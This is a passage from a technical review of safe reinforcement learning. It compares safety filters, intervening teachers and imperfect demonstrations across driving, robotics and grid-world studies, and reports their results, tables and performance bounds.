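Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two balancing tasks, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. On the harder task, in which a simulated drone has to hover at a fixed point, random replacement earned the most reward on average. Projection without a penalty did significantly worse than replacement. Penalising interventions improved both, and the penalised agents earned more than the average unfiltered one. But hovering is a favourable test because the target is itself a safe state, so an agent that learns the task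 also learns to avoid actions the filter would block.

Results from other tasks are mixed on which type of filter is best. In one driving study that Krasowski and colleagues cite, the agent with masking reached the goal less often than the agent with projection, perhaps because the masked agent had only three actions to choose from. In another, the agent with masking learned slightly faster than the one with projection.

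### Filtered and unfiltered learners on the same tasks

Oh and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated car, running each method five times. Their best filter simulated taking each proposed action and then trying to stop, and it allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. The unfiltered car used SAC, a standard learning algorithm, and its episode ended whenever it crossed a wall or hit a pillar.

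The filtered car had no accidents in training. When the task was to drive to a goal, it earned about the same return as the unfiltered car. When the task was to drive fast around a circle inside four walls, it learned much faster and ended with a higher return. One explanation, suggested by Oh and colleagues, is that an unfiltered car often hits the walls when it tries to go faster, while the filtered car spends its time on useful driving.

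This comparison favours the filter in two ways. An unfiltered car that crashed lost the reward from the rest of the episode, so it was also learning under a penalty. Oh and colleagues also had to train the filter's backup policy separately with a simulator, but their accident counts cover only the training of the driving policy.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) found that filtering slowed learning somewhat. The filter gives the agent a risk budget, such as a 1% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, and lets the agent decide where to use it. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a state where even the safest policy fails 5% of the time. This uses half a percentage point of the budget, so if the agent ends up elsewhere, it may still take a risk of about 0.56% (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.56% ≈ 1%). The agent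 can therefore take a risk where doing so improves its results, even if a fixed limit on each action might forbid it. The method requires a model of how actions lead to danger.

In most of the tasks, PPO with this filter learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO. The exception was Bridge Crossing, a 20×20 grid in which 4% of moves don't go as intended and the agent has to get past lava. Plain PPO learned almost immediately to go straight up. The filtered agent took much longer, because it had to find a bridge or, in the other version of the task, a way around the lava. It still ended with nearly the full reward.

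Most of the delay in Bridge Crossing probably comes from the safety requirement, since any safe agent has to find the longer route. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which had to learn safe behaviour without a filter, did significantly worse than the filtered agent in every task. Some of the delay may come from the method itself, because the agent has to learn how to divide its risk budget as well as where to go. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that these extra choices may slow convergence.

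Filtering can also help an agent learn a task it fails to learn by itself. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent has to do a task while an adversary tries to catch it. The unfiltered agent never learned to escape, so it kept getting caught and its reward stayed low. The filter blocked moves that would let the adversary catch the agent, so the agent could learn the task. On a map with lava, filtered agents earned high rewards early in training, while the unfiltered agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

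Blocking unsafe actions seems to speed up learning when the agent's attempts would otherwise usually end in failure before it had learned much. It slows learning when the agent could otherwise take a dangerous shortcut to the reward.

The agents in these experiments trained with the filter in place. If a designer adds it only after training, some of the agent's actions no longer have the effects they had during training. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the agent will then act suboptimally, and proposes letting it practice with a model of both the environment and the filter.

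### Filters that have to learn what is dangerous

A filter that starts with little data may prevent the agent from collecting more. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that are given the states each action can lead to but have to estimate the probabilities. Suppose the designer allows a 20% risk, and the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%. A cautious filter assumes 30% and blocks the action. If the true risk is 10%, more trials would show that the action is within the limit, but the agent can't make them while the action is blocked.

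They trained agents for 10,000 episodes in five simulated environments and averaged the results over 100 runs. In one environment, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table gives the final policy's average reward and its probability of an unsafe episode.

| Agent near the gravity well | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30.35 | 99.2% |
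| Filter that knows the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned filter, updated every 2,000 episodes | 12.92 | 8.2% |
| Learned filter, updated every 1,000 episodes | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Learned filter, updated every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0.0% |

The filter with the true probabilities cut the reward by about 10 points and made a policy that was nearly always fatal fairly safe, so most of that loss is probably unavoidable. The learned filter that was updated every 1,000 episodes cut the reward by another 12 points and was about as safe, so most of this further loss must come from blocking harmless actions or from the poor learning that followed.

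Updating the filter more often lowered the reward, even though the filter then used newer data. This is likely because a filter with no data rates every action as unsafe. When that happens, Brorholt and colleagues' design allows any action that looks about as safe as the safest one, so the agent can explore widely before the first update. After the update, the few routes the agent has tried look safer than the rest, and the filter keeps it on them. An early update therefore fixes the choice of route when the agent has seen very little.

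In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road that earns 5.12 points and a dangerous one that earns 9.57 but ends badly 40.1% of the time. With its standard settings, the learned filter kept the agent on the safe road. The whole loss of 4.45 points came from avoiding the dangerous road.

Brorholt and colleagues reduced the lock-in by letting the agent ignore the filter when it explored at random, which it did in 5% of steps. When they applied the filter to these steps too, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once it had one acceptable route. This made little difference where the first route was good enough, but the agent missed better routes near the gravity well and in a task where an ant has to get around a predator. A cautious filter can even make an agent less safe. In an aircraft task, it kept the agent on a familiar route when an untried one might have been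 safer.

### Filters that work from camera images

A robot with a camera often plans with a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. If a safety filter uses the same numbers, it can't react to anything the compression left out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions such filters refuse.

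Mootz and colleagues tested safety filters on a planner that pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. When the filter refuses a push, the ball brakes. They set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions, to compare how cautious the filters were at the same level of safety. One filter used the world model's own numbers, a second used a world model that had also learned to predict danger, and a third used a separate network that had learned only about safety. For reference, another filter used the exact positions of the ball and the block.

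| Filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Exact positions | 26% | 74% | 3% |
| World model | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained on danger too | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The share of goals reached covers only episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal. The refusal rates come from recorded random actions. The version of the separate safety network used with the planner refused 19% of safe actions.

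The world model's filter refused only slightly more safe actions than the filter with exact positions, but the planner reached about half as many goals with it. Which actions a filter refuses therefore matters as well as how many. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The world model's filter did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair, while the separate network's filter was right about both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

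They also prove a minimum number of refusals for a filter that sorts similar situations and actions into groups and makes one decision per group. If a group contains 90 safe actions and 10 unsafe ones, the filter can block the 10 only by refusing all 100. With the world model's numbers, 96% to 97% of safe actions shared a group with an unsafe one. With the separate network, the share was 44% to 46%. The filters they ran with the planner could make finer distinctions, so those filters refused far fewer actions.

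Stricter settings blocked many more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues allowed only 0.2% of unsafe actions through instead of 2%, the world model's filter blocked 67% of safe actions, up from 30%, and the separate network's filter blocked 28%, up from 16%. Their planner did not learn during the test, so the experiment did not measure any effect on learning. But an agent learning with the world model's filter would have the same safe actions blocked, and it would probably reach the goal and collect the reward less often.

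## Can a cautious teacher who takes over hold a student back?

A safety filter replaces an action because it is dangerous, but a teacher may take over for other reasons, such as preferring a different action. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learning driver behind a slow car. The student wants to overtake to arrive sooner, but the teacher prefers to follow. If the teacher takes over whenever their choices differ, the student never completes an overtake.

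The student loses time and never finds out what reward overtaking would have earned. This affects its learning in much the same way as the static bans that Chen studied.

### When every disagreement leads to a takeover

Xue and colleagues call this rule action-based intervention. The teacher takes over if the student's likelihood of choosing the teacher's actions is below a threshold. EGPO, the algorithm from *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), similarly replaces any student action that the teacher would be unlikely to choose.

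During training, the car follows a mixed policy, which is the teacher's policy during interventions and the student's the rest of the time. A step in Xue and colleagues' proof limits how far the return of this mixed policy can be from the teacher's:

|J(mixed) − J(teacher)| ≤ (1 − β) × D × R/(1 − γ)²

R is the largest reward for a single step and γ is the discount factor. D is the average difference between the teacher's and the student's action probabilities in the states the car visits. It ranges from 0, when the two policies are identical, to 2, when they have no action in common. β is the weighted intervention rate, the share of this disagreement that occurs while the teacher is in control. For example, the two policies might agree completely in eight states out of ten and disagree by the same amount in the other two. If the teacher takes over in one of those two, β is 0.5, although the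 teacher drives only a tenth of the time.

The published theorem replaces D with a term that depends on the threshold and on how random the teacher's actions are. But the threshold limits disagreement only in states where the student keeps control, so the version with D is safer to use.

Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. Returns then lie between 0 and 100, and R/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If D is 0.1 and β is 0.99, the mixed policy's return must be within 10 points of the teacher's. If β is 0.9, the limit is 100 points, which is the full range of possible returns, so the bound has no effect. The bound therefore keeps the mixed policy's return close to a cautious teacher's only when the teacher takes over at nearly every disagreement.

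### What the student can still learn

This bound covers the policy that collects the data, but the student will eventually drive alone. Xue and colleagues' appendix contains a second bound, which links the student to the mixed policy:

|J(student) − J(mixed)| ≤ β × D × R/(1 − γ)²

With D = 0.1 and β = 0.99, the limit is 990 points on a 100-point scale. Frequent takeovers keep the mixed policy close to the teacher, but they make the mixed policy's return a poor estimate of the student's. Under these bounds, the student could end up much better or much worse than its teacher.

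*UOPD* (2026), which studies language-model agents, proves that takeovers raise the assisted policy's return if the teacher's actions are, on average, better than the ones they replace. This gain appears before the student has learned anything.

A student can outperform its teacher because algorithms such as SAC can learn from another policy's actions. After watching the teacher drive fast on open roads, the student might infer that an empty lane is worth reaching. But it has no experience of passing a car, so it must guess what would happen.

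Some training methods also discourage disagreement. Xue and colleagues subtract a point from the student's reward on the step before each takeover, so that the student learns to manage without the teacher. If the teacher takes over at every disagreement, the student can avoid this penalty by learning to agree. Adding the two bounds shows that the student's return differs from the teacher's by at most D × R/(1 − γ)², whatever β is. A student that learns to agree everywhere therefore gets the same return as the teacher. The action-based rule performed poorly when Xue and colleagues tried it in their own algorithm.

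### Taking over only when an action would lose too much

Their alternative is value-based intervention, in which the teacher takes over when

V(s) − Q(s, student's action) > ε

V(s) is the return the teacher expects if it drives from state s onwards. Q is the return it expects if the student takes one action and the teacher drives after that, averaged over the actions the student might choose. The threshold ε is the largest expected loss the teacher will accept from one student action.

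Suppose the teacher expects 50 points from following the slow car. If the student pulls out and the teacher then steers back into the lane, the expected return is 49.5. The loss is 0.5, so a teacher with a threshold of 1.2 allows the move. The student can go on to overtake if no later step loses more than 1.2.

Xue and colleagues explain that this rule allows overtaking because it earns more reward. But Q is calculated as if the cautious teacher drives from the next step, so it may not include the benefit of a completed overtake. The rule can allow the manoeuvre simply because the estimated loss at each step is small. With a threshold of 0.2, the teacher in this example would still stop the student as it pulled out. If the teacher drives badly in the other lane, the estimated loss from letting the student go there would also be larger.

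The rule guarantees that

J(mixed) ≥ J(teacher) − ε/(1 − γ)

because no student action that the teacher allows loses more than ε. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.1 allows a total loss of at most 10 points. The rule sets no upper limit on the mixed policy's return.

In their driving tests, Xue and colleagues used ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, which allows a loss of 120 points. This is six times the reward for reaching the destination, so the guarantee is too loose to be of much use in those tests.

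The guarantee on harm is also loose. It relies on subtracting η points from the reward for each unit of harm. The mixed policy may then exceed the teacher's harm by up to ε/(η(1 − γ)) units, plus 1/η units for every point of return it earns above the teacher's. If η is 2 and the mixed policy earns 10 points more than the teacher, the second part alone allows 5 extra units of harm.

Their algorithm, TS2C, has to estimate the teacher's values. The teacher first drives for 50,000 steps, with random noise added to its actions so that it reaches more situations. Ten neural networks learn from this data to predict the return. The teacher takes over if their average prediction shows too large a loss, or if their predictions differ so much that the situation must be unfamiliar. This second condition could stop a student from overtaking just because the teacher has rarely done it. Xue and colleagues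 set the thresholds so that the teacher was in control less than 5% of the time, and changing the second threshold had little effect on performance.

### Students of strong and weak teachers

Xue and colleagues ran most of their tests in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates roads and traffic. They trained on 100 scenes, tested on 50 others and repeated each run with four random seeds. Their teachers were three policies saved at different stages of PPO's training, with high, medium and low performance.

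They compared TS2C with EGPO and with Importance Advising, which Torrey and Taylor introduced in 2013. In Importance Advising, the teacher takes over when some of its possible actions look much better than others, regardless of what the student proposes. The MetaDrive version sampled ten of the teacher's likely actions and intervened if their estimated values differed by more than 2.8.

TS2C reached about the same performance with all three teachers within 200,000 steps. EGPO and Importance Advising did much worse than TS2C with the medium and low teachers, because students trained with these methods were limited by how well their teachers performed. Both methods also caused more harm during training. The teacher's share of control fell quickly under TS2C but stayed high under EGPO.

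These results show that the takeover rule matters, but not whether a weak teacher is worse than none. Answering that requires comparing the students of weak teachers with learners without a teacher, such as SAC and PPO. Xue and colleagues found that TS2C earned more reward than SAC and PPO, with less harm in training, but their MetaDrive charts show EGPO and Importance Advising separately from those two learners.

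The high-performing teacher is a PPO agent that learned without a teacher and trained for longer than the weaker teachers. A student that ends up no better than the low-performing teacher is therefore worse off than an unrestrained learner with enough experience, though it might still be ahead of an unrestrained learner trained for the same number of steps.

Xue and colleagues tested EGPO alongside SAC on three MuJoCo tasks, which simulate physical movement. EGPO performed best on Pendulum, so its teacher was clearly better than none on that task. It struggled on Hopper and Walker, where a simulated robot has to move on one or two legs, though they do not state how its final scores compared with SAC's. They attribute the difference to the range of possible actions. Pendulum has a single control, and the best action is close to the teacher's, so a small correction is enough. On the other two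 tasks, the best actions are far from the teacher's.

EGPO's strictness also depends on how consistent the teacher is. EGPO performed very poorly with a teacher trained by SAC, because that teacher's actions varied less than the PPO teacher's. Suppose two teachers steer the same way on average, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and the second 0.1. A student that steers 0.3 degrees away from the average is within one standard deviation for the first teacher but three away for the second. The second teacher would intervene far more often, even if both drove equally well.

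The same rule holds a student back much less when the teacher is strong. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, the student succeeded on test roads about as often as the expert, and training caused very little harm. The student also drove more safely than the expert in the tests. An agent that only copied recorded driving caused even less harm, but it did so by driving slowly.

### A cautious teacher compared with no teacher

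*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with learners that have no teacher, using a simulated highway lane change. The teacher learned in a simpler environment and is safe but slow. The learners without a teacher, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, are still partly restrained by a cost limit.

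In Huang and colleagues' method, the teacher takes over when the time gap to another vehicle gets too short, and drives until the episode ends. Two other components control how the student learns from the teacher. One gives less weight to teacher actions that the student would be unlikely to choose. The other lowers the student's reward for actions the teacher would be unlikely to choose, and by more when the student is driving unsafely. The full method also adjusts how readily the teacher takes over. The table gives results in medium traffic.

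| Policy | Reward | Episodes with a crash | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 1% | 18.82 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, no teacher | 43.57 | 8% | 20.76 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no teacher | 42.54 | 5% | 20.31 |
| EGPO | 44.55 | 3% | 20.66 |
| Fixed takeover rule only | 37.30 | 39% | 20.09 |
| Fixed rule, with weighting | 41.76 | 21% | 19.37 |
| Fixed rule, with weighting and reward adjustment | 46.99 | 6% | 19.27 |
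| Full method | 47.34 | 1% | 21.80 |

The student with only the fixed takeover rule earned less reward and crashed far more often than either learner without a teacher. It also earned less than they did in light and heavy traffic. A teacher who takes over can therefore leave a student worse off in reward and safety.

But this student drove faster than the teacher and crashed 39 times as often, so it did not simply inherit the teacher's caution. One likely reason for the crashes is that the teacher always drove for the rest of the episode after a dangerous moment, so the student had little practice at getting out of trouble. With the two other components, the student earned 46.99 under the same fixed takeover rule, so most of the loss came from how the student learned from the teacher's driving.

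EGPO's result also counts against the idea that a cautious teacher always limits how much reward a student can earn. Its student earned 14 points more than the teacher and slightly more than the learners without one. In a test with recorded traffic from a US highway, the teacher didn't improve reward, with EGPO earning 44.36 and SAC-Lagrangian 44.89, but EGPO crashed in only 11% of episodes, compared with 39% for SAC-Lagrangian.

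Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex*, also train a teacher in a simple driving simulator, then use it to guide a student in a more realistic one. The teacher takes over when the estimated value of its action exceeds the student's by more than a certain tolerance. This tolerance grows during training until the takeovers stop, so that the student can explore alone and overcome the teacher's limitations. Zhou and colleagues report that students performed well even with suboptimal teachers.

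### Keeping the student near a baseline policy

A teacher can also restrain a student without taking over, if the training algorithm keeps the student's policy close to the teacher's. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of restraint. Its project page compares two driving instructors, a former racing driver who teaches unsafe driving and a former school bus driver who teaches inefficient driving.

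The SPACE algorithm updates the policy in three steps. It first changes the policy to earn more reward. It then moves the policy back to within a set distance of the baseline policy, measured by how much the two policies' action probabilities differ over an episode. Finally, it moves to the nearest policy that meets the cost limit.

The permitted distance starts small. It grows whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the last update, according to

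new distance = old distance + v × (cost − cost limit)²

where v is a constant. Suppose v is 1 and the cost limit is 0.5. If the reward falls while the student's cost is 0, the distance grows by 0.25. If it falls while the cost is 0.4, the distance grows by only 0.01. A student that starts near a very cautious baseline therefore gains freedom quickly, because it is far below the limit.

Yang and colleagues tested two flawed baselines on two simulated tasks with a cost limit of 0.5. In Gather, the agent collects green apples but may take only a few red ones. In Circle, it earns reward for moving around a wide circle but must stay in a smaller safe zone. One baseline had almost no cost and a low reward, while the other earned more reward but exceeded the cost limit.

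SPACE met the limit with both baselines. Students of the high-reward baseline improved faster at first, but students of the cautious one did later. Yang and colleagues explain that a student who starts well within the limit can use the baseline without breaking the limit. A cautious example can therefore be a good starting point if the student is allowed to move away from it.

SPACE earned less reward with a fixed permitted distance than with an adjustable one. In Circle, the adjustable version earned 2.3 times as much, so the fixed version lost more than half of what the student could have earned. Both versions had the same cost limit, so safety did not require this loss. It could be over-tightening loss, if the fixed distance excluded the better policies, or learning loss, if the student could have reached those policies but didn't.

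The algorithms that used a fixed weight to reward the student for staying close to the baseline had a similar problem. In a car-racing task, the baseline copied a human player who earned a reward of only about 5. These algorithms moved steadily closer to the human's driving, which lowered their reward. SPACE moved closer at first but further away later, and it earned at least 10% more than the best competing algorithm.

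Yang and colleagues also compared SPACE with PCPO, which they describe as SPACE without a baseline policy. On a traffic-merging task, SPACE earned more reward and met the limit sooner. However, its baseline was a policy that PCPO had already learned, so SPACE also benefited from PCPO's training. The comparison shows that an earlier policy can be useful, but not that SPACE needs less experience in total.

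SPACE may still hold the student back. Yang and colleagues do not guarantee that the permitted distance from the baseline will ever grow enough to include the best policy. They suggest running the algorithm several times, using each run's result as the baseline for the next.

### Staying closer where the teacher is consistent

A single distance treats all situations alike, although a teacher may be good in some and poor in others. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, set a separate distance for each state in robot tasks where a person can take over. When people guided a robot to pick up and hang a decorative knot, their actions were consistent during the pick-up but varied widely in the parts that needed precision. The algorithm, SiLRI, therefore requires

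|robot's action − average human action| ≤ κ × spread of human actions

where κ is a constant. With κ = 2, a spread of 1 millimetre keeps the robot within 2 millimetres of the average human movement, and a spread of 10 millimetres allows it 20.

SiLRI reached a 90% success rate about 18 minutes sooner than HIL-SERL, an earlier method that also learns from human takeovers, and took at most half the time. On longer tasks, SiLRI reached 100%, while other reinforcement learning methods struggled. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with HIL-SERL shows that a student can make better use of imperfect help, but it doesn't show that the help is better than none.

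A teacher can also be consistent without being good. A driver who always follows slow cars is consistent, so SiLRI's rule would keep the student close to that driver even when the student should overtake. The rule suits human errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it gives little protection against a teacher who is always too cautious. *BEE* (2026) also uses human corrections to set a limit that varies by state, rather than as actions to copy.

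Other recent robot systems compare the expected results of different actions, as TS2C does. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* describes a robot with one policy copied from demonstrations and another that is still learning. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimated value. If those estimates are accurate, the robot gives no special priority to actions copied from consistent but overcautious demonstrations.

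*UniIntervene* (2026) uses estimated values to detect when a robot has stopped making progress, then guides it towards a more promising position. Its experiments suggest that the main problem when real robots learn with human help is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. A takeover can give such robots more useful experience.

The successor system, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also learns when to hand back control. It averaged an 89.67% success rate over five tasks, 6 percentage points above the best alternative, with people in control only 0.77% of the time. On a ring-transfer task, the learning policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%. In tests without help, the policy's success rate rose from 0 to 88.33%, so the help had not left it dependent.

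## When do imperfect advice and demonstrations do more harm than good?

A teacher who demonstrates or advises can leave the student in control, unlike one who takes over. Such a teacher forbids nothing, so the student can still follow the best policy, and any return it loses is learning loss. That loss can still be large if the teacher acts on information the student can't see or if some of the advice is wrong.

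### The locked door

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent facing a row of N doors. The first has a combination lock with a fixed code that the agent doesn't initially know. The right code earns 1 point and a wrong code earns 0. The other doors are unlocked. One, chosen at random in each episode, hides a reward of 2 points, and each of the rest hides a penalty of 2 points.

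The teacher knows where the reward is and always opens that door, so it earns 2 points every time. The student sees the same row of doors in every episode and has no clue to the teacher's choice. The closest it can come to copying the teacher is to open one of the N − 1 unlocked doors at random, which has an expected return of

[2 − 2(N − 2)] / (N − 1) = −2(N − 3) / (N − 1)

A student who copies this perfect teacher scores −0.67 on average with four doors and −1.56 with ten. The best policy for someone who can't see behind the doors is to enter the code and earn 1 point. Even typing random codes would earn about 0, which is better than copying the teacher.

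More demonstrations would not help. Weihs and colleagues prove that if several situations look identical to the student, the policy that best fits the teacher's actions gives each action its average probability across those situations. With four doors, the student would choose each unlocked door a third of the time and never choose the locked one. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) describes the same pitfall for any expert whose actions differ greatly between such situations. The average can also be useless rather than harmful, and *PAST* (2026) constructs a case in which a language model learns nothing from a perfect teacher because the teacher's averaged actions match what the model already does.

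### Why a head start can set the student back

Designers often train a student by imitation first and then let it improve by reinforcement learning. In the locked-door problem, this is strictly worse than starting from nothing. An untrained agent that picks doors at random tries the lock in a quarter of its episodes. A student that has learned to copy the teacher almost never tries it, so it must unlearn that habit before it can start the same search for the code that the untrained agent faces.

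Weihs and colleagues tested this with four doors and a ten-digit code. Each digit was 0, 1 or 2, so there were 59,049 possible codes. They trained every method for about 300,000 steps under 50 random settings, and estimated the best result a user could expect from trying ten of those settings.

| Training method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 0 |
| Imitation only | −0.62 to −0.59 |
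| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | −0.50 to −0.17 |
| ADVISOR, their own method | 1 |
| Imitation, then ADVISOR | −0.13 to −0.10 |

The imitators came close to the predicted reward of −0.67. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost reward, but none of the students that began with imitation caught up with the agent that had no teacher. That agent did not solve the problem either, since its reward of 0 is what an agent earns if it chooses the locked door and never finds the code.

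A better-informed teacher also has no reason to demonstrate how to look for information. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and the goal is at one end, N steps away. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only i steps ahead, so it should pick a direction, walk until the end comes into view, and turn round if the goal isn't there. This takes 2N − i steps on average. A student that copies the teacher instead steps left or right at random, with equal probability, until it sees an end. With N = 10 and i = 1, the student takes 19 steps on average if it searches systematically and 91 if it copies the teacher.

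### Copying only what the student can copy

ADVISOR, short for adaptive insubordination, decides in each situation how much the student should learn from the teacher and how much from reward. It trains a second policy purely by imitation, using only what the student can see. If this imitator predicts the teacher's action well, the student can copy the teacher there. The weight on imitation is

w = e^(−α × d)

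and the weight on reward is 1 − w. Here d measures how far the imitator's action probabilities are from the teacher's, and α controls how quickly the weight falls as they diverge. If the teacher always names a single action, w equals the probability the imitator gives that action, raised to the power α.

Suppose α is 4. In front of the four doors, the imitator gives the teacher's choice a probability of one third, so w is about 1%. The student therefore learns from reward and finds that the locked door (0 points) beats the others (−0.67 on average). At the lock, the correct digits are the same in every episode, so the imitator can learn them from the teacher. If it gives the right digit a probability of 95%, w is 81% and the student copies that digit. So the same teacher that left its imitators about 0.6 points worse off than no teacher could leave a more selective student 1 point better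 off.

Results on other tasks show how much the value of copying varies. The first two rows of the table give rewards of at most 1, and the last two give success rates.

| Task | No teacher | Imitation only | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with lava | 0 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Crossing a grid with walls | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Reaching a given point in a building | 79.0% | 76.7% | 88.2% |
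| Finding an object in a building | 31.6% | 13.6% | 29.9% |

On the two grids, the agent without a teacher learned almost nothing, so even a student that only imitated did far better. In the object search, imitation cut the success rate by more than half. After a tenth of the training on that task, ADVISOR had a success rate of 22.7%, against 11.1% without a teacher, but it had no advantage at the end.

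ADVISOR's results on the grids also depended on the form of teaching. A version that learned from recorded demonstrations scored 0.96 and 0.97 there but 0 on the locked door. A designer would therefore need some idea of how the teacher's information differs from the student's before choosing a version.

*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman et al., 2023) also reintroduces reward when following the expert isn't enough. The method first trains a student to follow the expert and estimates how well that student does from each situation. These estimates then guide the exploration of a second student, which starts from scratch.

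### Students that did worse than learners with no teacher

The locked door was designed to make imitation fail. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) tested four earlier teacher-based methods on less contrived tasks, alongside a student that learned by reinforcement learning alone.

In Corners, an agent in the middle of a 9×9 grid must reach one corner, and only the teacher knows which. The student can always succeed by walking to any corner and then round the edge, which takes at most 28 of the 60 steps allowed. In TunnelVision, the agent must cross a grid of random obstacles. The teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells, while the student sees only the three in front of it and must turn to see the rest. In CollectHealth, the agent gathers boxes in a room. The teacher knows where they are, while the student must find them with a camera. In QuarterCheetah, a simulated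 robot must run fast, and the student sees only the right half of each image.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest of the methods, copies recorded actions. In DAgger, the student acts and the teacher labels the situations the student gets into. COSIL is ordinary reinforcement learning with an added reward for agreeing with the teacher. SITT penalises the teacher during its own training for actions the student can't copy. The first three columns give success rates and the last gives return.

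| Student's training | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| COSIL | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −308 |
| SITT | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |

On three of the four tasks, every earlier method left the student worse off than having no teacher. On the fourth, CollectHealth, only DAgger did better than no teacher, and its lead of 0.06 was smaller than the typical variation between runs without a teacher.

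COSIL's failure on TunnelVision is especially informative because COSIL uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm as the student without a teacher and adds only a pull towards the teacher's actions. With that pull, success fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Mammadov and colleagues used a fixed setting for the pull, so a weaker pull might have done less damage.

In a test of the cause, the students saw what the teachers saw, or the whole image in QuarterCheetah. All four earlier methods then matched or came close to their teachers on every task, so the students had been failing mainly because they lacked this information.

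RAIL, the paper's own method, removes the mismatch by restricting the information the teacher can use. One neural network compresses the teacher's observations into a short code, and another compresses the student's. Training pushes the two codes to match whenever they describe the same moment, so they keep only what both the teacher and the student can see. The teacher learns to act from this code alone, and the student then uses the teacher's policy directly. In Corners, a separate network predicted the target corner from the teacher's code correctly 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, but it always predicted the agent's position correctly.

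The teacher still succeeded in every Corners and TunnelVision episode, but it had to find routes that did not depend on its private information, which the student could also follow. When Mammadov and colleagues let the reward shape the codes, private information leaked back in and the student's success rate fell to 0.28 on Corners and 0.18 on TunnelVision.

On those two tasks, students without a teacher already succeeded every time, so RAIL only removed the harm of having one. The gains came on the two tasks with images, where learning from reward alone is harder. The QuarterCheetah comparison is less certain, because the learner without a teacher became unstable and Mammadov and colleagues had to train it with a much lower learning rate. RAIL also needs matching observations from teacher and student, which are easy to get in a simulator but may not exist elsewhere.

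*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), an earlier study of the same idea, shows why the comparison with no teacher matters. In May, it reported TunnelVision success rates of 0.19 for behaviour cloning, 0.72 for SITT and 1.00 for its own method. Those results make SITT look like a great improvement on cloning. The November study found similar rates for cloning and SITT, but its learner without a teacher scored 1.00, so SITT had only made the teacher less harmful.

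### When a better-informed teacher is worth copying

A teacher's extra information does less harm if the student can infer it from past observations. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *To Distill or Decide?* using simulated walking robots. The teachers knew the exact state of the robot's body, while the students saw only the last few images.

Their theory covers a sensor that gives a misleading reading with a small probability δ. If the student robot's movements are fully predictable, it can soon work out its true state from earlier readings, provided it remembers enough of them. The total harm from copying the teacher is then at most proportional to δ, however long the episode lasts. If the state changes at random, earlier readings may not help the student identify its current state. Each step then brings a new chance of a mistake, and in the worst case the total harm is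 proportional to δ times the number of steps. With δ at 1%, the student would misread its state about once in every 100 steps, no matter how much it remembered.

The experiments followed the same pattern. When the robots' motors were precise, DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and needed less computing time than reinforcement learning from images, even counting the time to train the teacher. Simple behaviour cloning kept up only on the easiest task. Song and colleagues then added random noise to the motors. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger, and giving the imitating student more past images didn't help.

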